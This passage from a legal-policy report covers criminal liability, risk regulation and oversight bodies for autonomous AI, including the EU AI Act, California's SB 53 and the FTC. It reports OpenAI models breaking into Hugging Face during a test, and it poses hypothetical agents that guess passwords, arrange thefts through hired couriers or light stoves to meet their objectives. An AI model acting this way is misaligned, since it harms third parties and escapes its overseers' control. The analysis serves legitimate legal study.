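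Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions to programs, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Ayres and Balkin would presume the intention, whereas Gervais and Nay would look for evidence in each case. For compensation, the simpler approach is usually enough, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the program planned it. The objection is stronger where deliberate conduct carries a heavier sanction. But even good evidence that a program followed a plan doesn't show that any person shared it, which is a serious difficulty in criminal law.

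### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). US federal law, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they did something a human hacker might go to prison for. But if no employee meant them to do it, nobody had the intention this offence requires.

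The law holds a person responsible for a crime they commit through someone who doesn't know about it. A smuggler who hides drugs in a tourist's suitcase is guilty, and the tourist, an "innocent agent", is not. The same rule should cover a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to steal, but it makes no one guilty if the person directing the AI agent is innocent too.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent selects a crime as the best way to complete it. The agent then hires people through online labour platforms to do the physical work. A courier, for example, might collect a parcel without knowing it was stolen. The user asked for nothing illegal, the courier suspected nothing, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind.

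Prosecutors may then charge whoever was closest to the accident. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use the case in *Operational Agency* to show how blame can fall on the nearest human. The example is imperfect because the driver had been distracted, but the driver didn't design a system that depended on one person watching the road for hours.

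Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent guesses a password and copies a confidential price list. Even if the manager did not intend this, not every crime requires intention. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person is criminally negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk and their failure was a gross departure from reasonable care.

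| What the manager did | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| Hoped the agent would break in | Intention |
| Knew it had broken into two other companies, and let it run unchanged | Recklessness |
| Ignored obvious warnings and never checked what it might do | Criminal negligence, if the failure was gross |
| Tested it, limited its access and had no reason to expect a break-in | No fault |

Only the first manager clearly meets the intention requirement for unauthorised access. If the agent had instead killed someone, the second and third managers might be guilty of a form of homicide, because the law punishes some reckless and grossly negligent killings. So the gap is widest for crimes such as hacking and theft, and narrower for deaths.

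Recklessness seems the best minimum standard for closing this gap in serious cases. It punishes people for knowingly taking a risk, and each published incident makes it harder for a large developer to deny knowing. But a manager who never looks at the agent's records may remain unaware of the risk. American courts deal with this partly through wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Some courts have also combined the knowledge of several employees. If one employee knew that the agent broke into websites and another knew that it was running unsupervised, a court might treat the company as knowing both.

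Criminal negligence would cover more people, including some who simply didn't understand what they were dealing with. This is easier to justify for a company that deploys agents commercially than for a tenant who misunderstood one. Krook goes further and proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge, along with an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. The bypassing offence is sound because it punishes a deliberate act, but convicting an unsuspecting courier because the risk was supposedly common knowledge would be harsh. Krook also proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. Fining companies for these is less open to that objection.

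Another approach is to prevent the crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws, because they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person. This would protect victims better than prosecution afterwards, but courts would still need a rule for agents that disobey.

### Operational agency

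Mukherjee and Chang propose a method, "operational agency", that uses three features of an AI system as evidence of whether the people behind it were at fault.

| Feature of the system | Human fault it may reveal | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it pursues | Intention | The training reward or fine-tuning data |
| What it can predict | Foresight | Logged warnings and risk scores |
| How its makers restrained it | Lack of care | Safeguards, tests and approval steps |

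A court would then work out how each developer, deployer and user contributed. If a user tricked a well-protected agent into breaking the law, most of the blame would fall on the user. If a harmless request led the agent to commit a crime because of safeguards known to be weak, most of the blame would fall on the developer. If the behaviour was truly unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound, nobody would be at fault.

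If investigators in the price-list case found that the developer had rewarded the agent for obtaining passwords, that would be powerful evidence of intention. A log in which the agent rated its own plan as probably illegal, together with the lack of any mechanism to stop the plan, would support a finding of negligence, or of recklessness if someone had read such logs and done nothing.

Evidence about a system's goals is less reliable than it looks. The goal a system learns may differ from its reward, and rewarding a customer service system for closing tickets doesn't show that anyone wanted to mistreat customers. Using goals to infer intention works well when someone wrote a malicious objective, but existing law already handles those cases most easily.

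Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should answer for risks reflected in a model's training data. Taken literally, this would treat the developer of a large language model as aware of nearly every danger anyone has described on the internet. A warning that the system produced about a specific plan is much better evidence, but it shows only what the developer could have known. A criminal court that requires intention or recklessness must still find a person who knew, and operational agency can't replace that finding. It is most useful as a guide to which records investigators should demand.

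### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek further human input.

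The directive also requires developers to minimise the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive therefore makes the intended goal, rather than the programmed one, the standard for judging the weapon. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the directive is a policy on designing and using weapons and doesn't create a way to compensate the victims of a mistake.

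Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy missile launchers, and it attacks a bus full of civilians because the bus resembles a launcher. A human soldier who deliberately attacked the bus would commit a war crime. The commander didn't intend to attack the bus and, if the weapon had passed its tests, may not have been reckless either.

*War Torts* (Crootof 2016) argues that an autonomous weapon's actions could seriously violate the law of war without anyone being criminally responsible. It proposes holding states liable for the resulting injuries even if no individual was at fault, much as tort law makes companies pay for some accidents. This suits the bus case because the state chose the weapon, gains the military advantage and can afford to pay. Liability would also give the state a reason to test more carefully. Enforcement would be difficult because victims would need a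 court or commission with power over a state that may deny the attack happened. Payment should not replace the prosecution of a commander who knew that the weapon confused buses with launchers.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific kinds of arms. In November 2026 they decided to begin developing international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. A nonbinding text could still set shared standards for testing and human control, but it would not give the families of the people on the bus a right to compensation.

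## How do rules made in advance handle a system's purpose and its unexpected behaviour?

A court can decide after an accident what people should have foreseen, but a regulator writing a safety rule has to decide beforehand what a machine is for, what could go wrong and what its developer must check. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers few duties for most systems but many for "high-risk" ones. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its developer says it is for.

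### Objectives and purposes in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Autonomy means some independence from human involvement. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so an ordinary thermostat falls outside the definition.

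The European Commission explained the terms "explicit objectives" and "implicit objectives" in its 2025 *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, developers encode explicit objectives directly, whereas implicit objectives emerge from the system's behaviour, training data or interactions. Explicit objectives are therefore close to programmed goals, and implicit objectives can include learned goals.

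The intended purpose is the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under Recital 12, a system's objectives may differ from this purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat objectives as internal to the system and the purpose as external, which includes the setting where people will use the system. For example, a company's AI assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately and the purpose of helping one department do its work.

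The intended purpose differs slightly from the intended goal because it depends on what the developer wrote or advertised rather than what its engineers privately hoped for. This makes the purpose easier to prove. Recital 12 only recognises that objectives and purposes can differ, and the duty to address the difference comes from other parts of the Act.

### An ambulance system with the wrong objective

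Suppose a developer sells a system for dispatching ambulances, a use the Act lists as high-risk. The developer states in the instructions that the system helps dispatchers reach the patients in greatest medical need first, but trained it to minimise the average time patients take to arrive at hospital.

One ambulance is free. Collecting a patient with a suspected heart attack and driving to hospital would take 40 minutes. Four patients with minor injuries live nearby and would take 10 minutes each.

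| Order | Heart patient arrives after | Average for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patient first | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Heart patient last | 80 minutes | 36 minutes |

The system puts the heart patient last, which meets its objective and defeats its purpose.

The Act's rules on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" don't cover this fault, because the dispatchers used the system for what it was sold to do. Misuse means using a system outside its intended purpose, as a result of foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

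Article 9 also requires the developer to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Recital 65 adds that these include risks from the system's interaction with its environment. This duty probably applies, since an engineer who imagined a system that optimised only the average would soon see the problem. But the developer could argue that the particular failure was hard to foresee, which again raises the dispute over how broadly to describe a risk.

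The duty to test avoids most of that dispute. Before release, the developer must test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds suited to that purpose. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so average arrival time alone is the wrong measure. A better test might require 95% of patients with life-threatening conditions to arrive within 45 minutes. The system would probably fail that test even if nobody had foreseen why.

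How much this duty demands depends on the stated purpose. If the instructions had promised only to "reduce average waiting times", the purpose would have matched the objective. The developer would still have had to look for risks to health, but the performance test would have been easier to pass. Advertising slightly limits a developer's ability to narrow the purpose this way, because an advertised claim that the system "puts the sickest first" becomes part of the purpose.

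Grieman and Early (2023) warn in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation* that good test results can mislead, as they did with a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Similarly, a dispatch system might learn to treat longer emergency calls as more serious. It could pass every test and still give too low a priority to a caller who is having a heart attack and hangs up early.

Other duties apply if the fault survives testing. Dispatchers must be able to override the system, although this helps only if they notice the heart patient at the bottom of the list. After release, the developer must collect data on how the system performs and use it to evaluate further risks. If the system causes a patient's death, the developer must report the death within ten days of learning of it.

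However, the provision in Article 9 that requires measures against the foreseeable risks of intended use oddly doesn't mention risks that come from misuse or emerge only after release. The sensible reading is that a risk discovered after release is then a known risk, so the developer must address it at the next review. The Act also covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it lets some risk remain if it is "judged to be acceptable".

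### The July 2026 amendment

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*).

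| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as ambulance dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public ambulance service that bought the faulty system in 2026 could therefore use it for years before the high-risk rules applied. Discovering unexpected behaviour would not end the exemption, because the system's design would not have changed.

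The amendment also affects the stove agent. Home heating is not a listed high-risk use, but an AI system can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of certain products. Systems used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer count, unless their "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. The Act measures performance by purpose, which suggests that defeating the purpose is a failure, although the developer would say that the agent did not malfunction because lighting the burner was the cheapest way to meet its objective. The agent would probably escape the high-risk rules either way, because ordinary electric stoves aren't among the products that need an outside safety assessment.

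The new ban on intimate images relies less on a system's purpose. It applies to a developer if the system is intended to make such images, but also if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design and the safeguards are inadequate. A developer can't avoid the ban by calling its product a general image editor. The word "reproducible" seems to exclude a single freak result, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a system that produces a banned image once in 10,000 attempts, since a determined user could reproduce that result by trying often enough.

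This wording would be harder to apply to agents in general. Legislators could describe the banned images precisely because they already knew about them, but they can't list every harmful thing an agent with access to a computer might do.

### Models without a single purpose

A general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applications and operate a stove. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, writes that the idea of an intended purpose "sits oddly" with such systems. Some developers were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their regulatory burden.

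In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters' version of the article, Microsoft forbids customers from using its Copilot assistant to screen job applications, and an employer does it anyway. The employer may have changed the system's intended purpose and so taken on all the duties of a high-risk system's developer, perhaps without realising. A lawyer at the firm William Fry calls these rules a potential "massive time bomb".

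Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must normally help whoever takes over these duties by sharing technical documents, describing known limitations and failure modes, and providing access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave an employer responsible for testing a model it knows little about. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse doesn't solve this, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

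The Act has separate rules for the most powerful models. It presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, names four systemic risks to consider in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

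These duties suit general-purpose models better because they are based on what a model can do. A developer must consider whether its model could attack computer systems, whatever purpose it advertises. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so these duties may not have applied at the time to the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

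In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that "systemic risk" mostly stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that the AI Act leaves developers to decide much of what the term means. Carey also finds a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems built on them. If the stove agent runs on one of the most powerful models, the model's developer must consider EU-wide risks, which don't include a kitchen fire. The agent's developer would have to manage smaller risks only if the agent were high-risk, which it probably isn't. So the Act may not require either company to check whether the agent could start a fire.

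This is a fair criticism of the AI Act but less so of EU law as a whole. General product safety law still requires consumer products to be safe, and the revised product liability rules could make the agent's developer pay for the harm.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review significant changes to a medical device, which makes it difficult for manufacturers to retrain their software regularly. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time. In its 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA says a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

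Suppose a company retrains its tumour-detection program every three months. It need not predict what each version will learn, but it must decide in advance how it will identify a bad one. Its plan allows it to release a new version only if that version finds at least 92% of tumours overall and does no more than one percentage point worse in any age group. The company could not release a version that found 94% overall but did four points worse in patients under 40.

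A plan can't cover every change. If the company wanted the program to predict how long patients would live, it would have to submit a new application to the FDA because the intended use would be different. If the plan didn't require separate test results for patients with breast implants, the program could pass every test despite a fault affecting only them. The company and the FDA would then have to rely on the usual rules for reporting injuries and recalling devices.

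Under the AI Act, a change after release can count as a "substantial modification" if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the high-risk rules. Developers who describe future changes well can therefore avoid repeating the assessment.

### Looking for unknown dangers on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The danger can come from a working system that isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, or from foreseeable misuse by drivers. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 addresses problems like the one in the Uber test car, whose software did not account for jaywalkers.

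The standard sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first redesign or restrict the system to deal with known hazards. They then search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, and continue to monitor cars after sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to foresee every danger, but it must assume it has missed some and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

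How well road testing works depends on how many kinds of hazard a car can meet. Imagine two cars that each meet a hazard 10 times in every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of hazard, and the second faces 1,000, each ten times rarer. Engineers drive both cars for 10 million miles and fix every kind of hazard they encounter.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 1,000 |
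| How often each occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| Kinds found in testing | About 63 | About 95 |
| Hazardous situations left per million miles | About 3.7 | About 9 |

Engineers find and fix more hazards in the second car, yet it remains far more dangerous than the first. A long list of fixed problems is therefore weak evidence of safety. The rate at which testing still finds new problems is more informative.

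ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it doesn't specify who should pay when an unknown hazard injures someone. A claimant could still use it in court to show that a careful manufacturer would have searched for unknown hazards.

### Judging the car by how it drives

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how a self-driving car drives, regardless of the objective in its code. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

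Each authorised car must have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for ensuring it continues to meet the test. If a car's software rewards it for finishing journeys quickly, and it learns to pass too close to cyclists, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The regulator does not have to show that anyone foresaw what the car would learn. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Special inspectors can investigate accidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame.

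The company still has to foresee problems to get the car authorised and keep it on the road, but failing to foresee one isn't an excuse. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has seen how this works in practice.

Comparing machines with human drivers is also complicated. Suppose human drivers cause 50 serious injuries per billion miles and automated cars cause 30, but ten of those 30 result from mistakes that no competent person would make, such as driving off with a pedestrian under the car. The automated cars are safer overall, but it would be hard to call all their driving competent. The safety principles will have to specify how much such mistakes matter.

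| Rules | What the maker must foresee | What happens when foresight fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Foreseeable risks of intended use and misuse | It monitors the system, reports serious incidents and corrects faults |
| FDA change plans | Types of change, and how to tell whether one is safe | It withholds versions that fail, and reports or recalls harmful ones |
| ISO 21448 | That unknown hazards exist, and roughly how much risk they add | It investigates the new hazard and improves the system |
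| Automated Vehicles Act | How to keep the car driving to the required standard | The regulator can order changes, fine the company or suspend authorisation |

The British approach requires the least speculation about what a machine has learned, and it works because people already roughly agree on what good driving is. Legislators could write similar rules for a home agent, such as forbidding it to leave a burner on unattended. But no single standard could cover an agent that negotiates contracts, writes software and runs a kitchen.

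### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

All four approaches try to reduce risk to an acceptable level so that people can use the technology. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski argues that regulators who choose risk regulation tend to assume that companies will use a technology and that their own job is to fix its problems, when sometimes it would be better not to use it at all. Risk regulation also works poorly for harms that are hard to measure.

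Kaminski also objects that risk regulation can make policy decisions look technical. In the ambulance example, requiring 95% of the most urgent patients to arrive within 45 minutes looks like an engineering specification, but it allows the other 5% to wait longer. If most of those patients live in remote villages, the requirement is also a decision about how to treat rural people. Article 9 requires somebody to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and in practice that will often be the developer.

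Kaminski adds that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate injured people, and that the lighter versions common in AI lack the feedback that lawsuits provide. When a court orders a company to pay for a new kind of accident, other companies learn about the danger and have a reason to prevent it, whereas nobody may learn anything from a risk assessment kept in a company's files.

These criticisms apply unevenly to the AI Act. It bans some uses, so it doesn't assume that every technology should go ahead. Its monitoring and incident reports provide some feedback, although less than a public trial would. It doesn't compensate victims, but they can still sue under other laws. Kaminski's point about hidden policy decisions is the hardest to answer, because every threshold involves one. Publishing the thresholds, with reasons, would at least let patients and voters object to them.

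### Hazards nobody has contemplated

Some dangers may be so unfamiliar that no developer, regulator or court would think of them beforehand. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) argues that these call for safety regulation in advance, because the company responsible may be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay for the harm. Liability gives such a company less reason to be careful, as the example of the $500 million accident showed.

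The paper draws on a model by the economist Steven Shavell. A company that could pay for any harm would choose its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm would minimise x + p(x) × y instead.

Suppose the harm is $1 billion and its probability is 0.1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is what the company spends on prevention, in millions of dollars. A company that could pay for the full harm would spend $9 million, which would reduce the probability to 1%. A company with only $40 million would spend $1 million, which would reduce the probability only to 5%.

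The model supports regulating any harm too large for a company to pay for, but it doesn't show how to regulate a danger nobody has imagined. Neither a company nor a regulator can calculate p(x) for such a danger.

Even when regulators can't foresee a danger, they can require precautions against it, such as limiting what a system can access, ensuring that people can stop it, and releasing it gradually. Suppose a new home agent has an unknown fault that will start a fire in one home in every 1,000 during its first month. If the developer installs it in 2 million homes at once, there will be about 2,000 fires. If the developer starts with 5,000 homes, there will be about five, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. The developer could then stop the release without having predicted the fault.

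Gradual release would not catch all unexpected behaviour. If the agent lights the stove only when the boiler fails on a freezing night, a trial in June would not reveal it. A limit on what the agent can do with the stove would protect people even if the trial missed this behaviour.

The main objection to rules against unknown dangers is that they have no natural limit, since a regulator can always imagine something terrible happening. Delaying a spelling checker for a year on that basis would be unreasonable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* suggests matching the Act's requirements to how severe and uncertain the risks are. For unknown dangers, the most practical guide to severity is what the system can affect. An agent that can only suggest a thermostat setting needs few precautions, while one that controls the heating in a million homes should have strict limits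 even if nobody can say how it would go wrong.

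## Which institutions are competent to regulate autonomous systems, and what must they know?

Somebody has to set those limits, check that developers keep to them and deal with the harm that happens anyway. Scherer divides this work among legislatures, agencies and courts, according to what each knows and when it can act.

Voters elect legislators, so legislators have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept and whether a machine should ever take over certain police or military decisions. But legislators know little about technology and have little time to learn. After the 2012 elections, Democratic campaign officials advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls. Legislators learn mostly from lobbyists and from hearings that few of them attend. They can address this by setting the aim,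 delegating the details to a body that knows more, and keeping the power to cut its budget or abolish it.

An agency can hire specialists who work on one industry all year, investigate on its own initiative, and write a rule before anyone gets hurt. But Scherer doubts that these advantages fully apply to AI. When a technology is new, the only people who understand it may be those building it, and companies can pay them more than an agency can. A US federal agency that wants a new rule must also prepare an analysis, get White House approval and invite public comments, and the product may be obsolete by then.

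Courts are good at finding out what happened in one accident, because each side can make the other hand over documents, but they are much worse at finding out what usually happens. If an investment program makes one terrible trade but leaves most clients richer, a court hears only from the client who lost money. Courts also have to wait for a claim, and lawyers choose claims for the likely payout, not for the danger to the public. Scherer also objects that the parties pick and pay the expert witnesses, and quotes the lawyer Peter Huber's remark that "a Ph.D. can be found to swear to almost any 'expert' proposition". This is a little unfair to American federal judges, who have to screen expert evidence for reliability and have had stricter instructions about it since 2023.

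Scherer concludes that legislatures should set the goals, agencies should write the detailed rules, and courts should decide who pays after an accident.

### Four obstacles to regulating in advance

Dangerous twentieth-century industries needed factories, expensive equipment and workers on site, so regulators rarely had trouble finding them. Scherer gives four reasons why AI could be harder to regulate in advance. Development may be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It may be diffuse, with people in several countries working on one component. It may be discrete, with separate components made by people who never coordinated. It may be opaque, because companies keep their code secret and outsiders can't work out what it does by examining the product.

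Scherer's example of diffuse work is scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning software. On one day in April 2015, nine people changed it 19 times. Two were in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India, and some gave no location. None of them could know who would later use the library or what they would build with it.

Scherer also predicted, correctly, that the most advanced work would still end up in large companies because it would need so much money and computing power. California now defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The typical laptop in Scherer's article, which does 50 billion operations a second, would need about 63 million years to do that many. Ten thousand modern AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 290 days and more than ten megawatts of electricity, far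 more than someone working at home could supply.

But the obstacles return once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it on far less equipment than was needed to train it.

| Obstacle | Training a frontier model | Adapting an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Discreet | Weak, because it takes huge data centres | Strong |
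| Diffuse | Weak, because one company employs most of the people | Strong |
| Discrete | Moderate, because chips, data and tests come from other firms | Strong |
| Opaque | Strong, because the weights and records are secret | Weaker, because anyone can test the weights, though the training data is often secret |

Opacity therefore follows the opposite pattern from the other problems. A regulator can easily find a frontier developer but can't see inside it, while anyone can inspect an open-weight model, though its users may be impossible to find.

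Scherer worried that companies would move abroad to escape strict rules. A company can't quickly move a data center, and moving doesn't help if the rules apply to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's do. Open weights are harder to regulate because no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Regulators have to act before the weights are published or regulate the people who deploy the model. In the stove case, a rule that no software may leave a burner on unattended would apply to the agent's developer whichever model the agent ran on.

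### California and Congress

Scherer expected state laws to achieve little, since each would cover only a small fraction of AI research. California turned out to be an exception because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their report influenced SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, so in this instance a legislature was able to draw on outside expertise. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

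SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a developer accused of ignoring it could raise the familiar dispute over how broadly to describe it.

The law also delegates in a way Scherer didn't recommend, by leaving the content of the plan largely to the developer rather than to an agency. It doesn't require an outside audit, though the vetoed bill would have. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a plan.

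SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has a large gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under the law. Legislators wrote the definition less than a year before the attack and didn't anticipate it.

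Congress could preempt SB 53 by replacing it with a national law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

Several proposals followed in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban would cover much of SB 53, but probably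 not ordinary negligence law or AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. The FRONTIER Act came in July. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

A Senate draft went further in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models would be the strongest measure, but under the duty of care someone would again have to decide what a careful developer should have foreseen.

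None of these is law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports dozens of AI bills in Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, although a federal standard could follow.

Developers have offered Congress their own expertise. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Scherer warned about this dependence on lobbyists, though a bill written by lobbyists can still be well drafted.

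A national law with duties at least as strong as those in California's SB 53 would be better than a different law in every state. But banning state laws and putting little in their place would be worse than keeping the current patchwork, because the reports SB 53 requires are among the few that American developers must make.

### The FTC and the EU AI Office

The Federal Trade Commission has moved faster than Congress. By mid-October 2026 it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic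 has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The order was part of a general study, and the FTC can ask such questions without suspecting wrongdoing. No court had to find anyone liable first, which supports Scherer's view of agencies.

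But the FTC is using a consumer protection law that Congress wrote long before modern AI. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The law is well suited to false claims about a model's safety but poorly suited to an attack on another company during a private test. It also doesn't let the FTC license models or approve them before release.

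If the agency interpreted its powers broadly, it would have to convince a judge that the law allowed it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. The ruling moves some decisions from agencies, which Scherer thought knew the most about technology, to courts, which know much less. Congress can avoid this problem by passing a law that clearly delegates those decisions to an agency.

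The European Union clearly delegated supervision of general-purpose models under the AI Act to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

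These powers are only four months old, so their practical value is unclear. The office may also be too small, since only some of the more than 125 staff the Commission reported in 2025 are engineers who can test AI. Others are lawyers, economists and people who promote it.

| Body | Size | Can it demand records? | Can it make a developer change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
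| FTC | Asked for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff for 2026 | Yes | Only through a legal case or a settlement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | No | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Mostly works on disasters such as fires and earthquakes | It receives the reports that SB 53 requires | No |

The FTC's budget is modest for an agency that also handles fraud, privacy and mergers across most of the American economy. For 2026, it requested about $42 million less than its budget for the year before. The British institute has money and more than 100 technical staff, but it can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

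### Six years from crash to verdict

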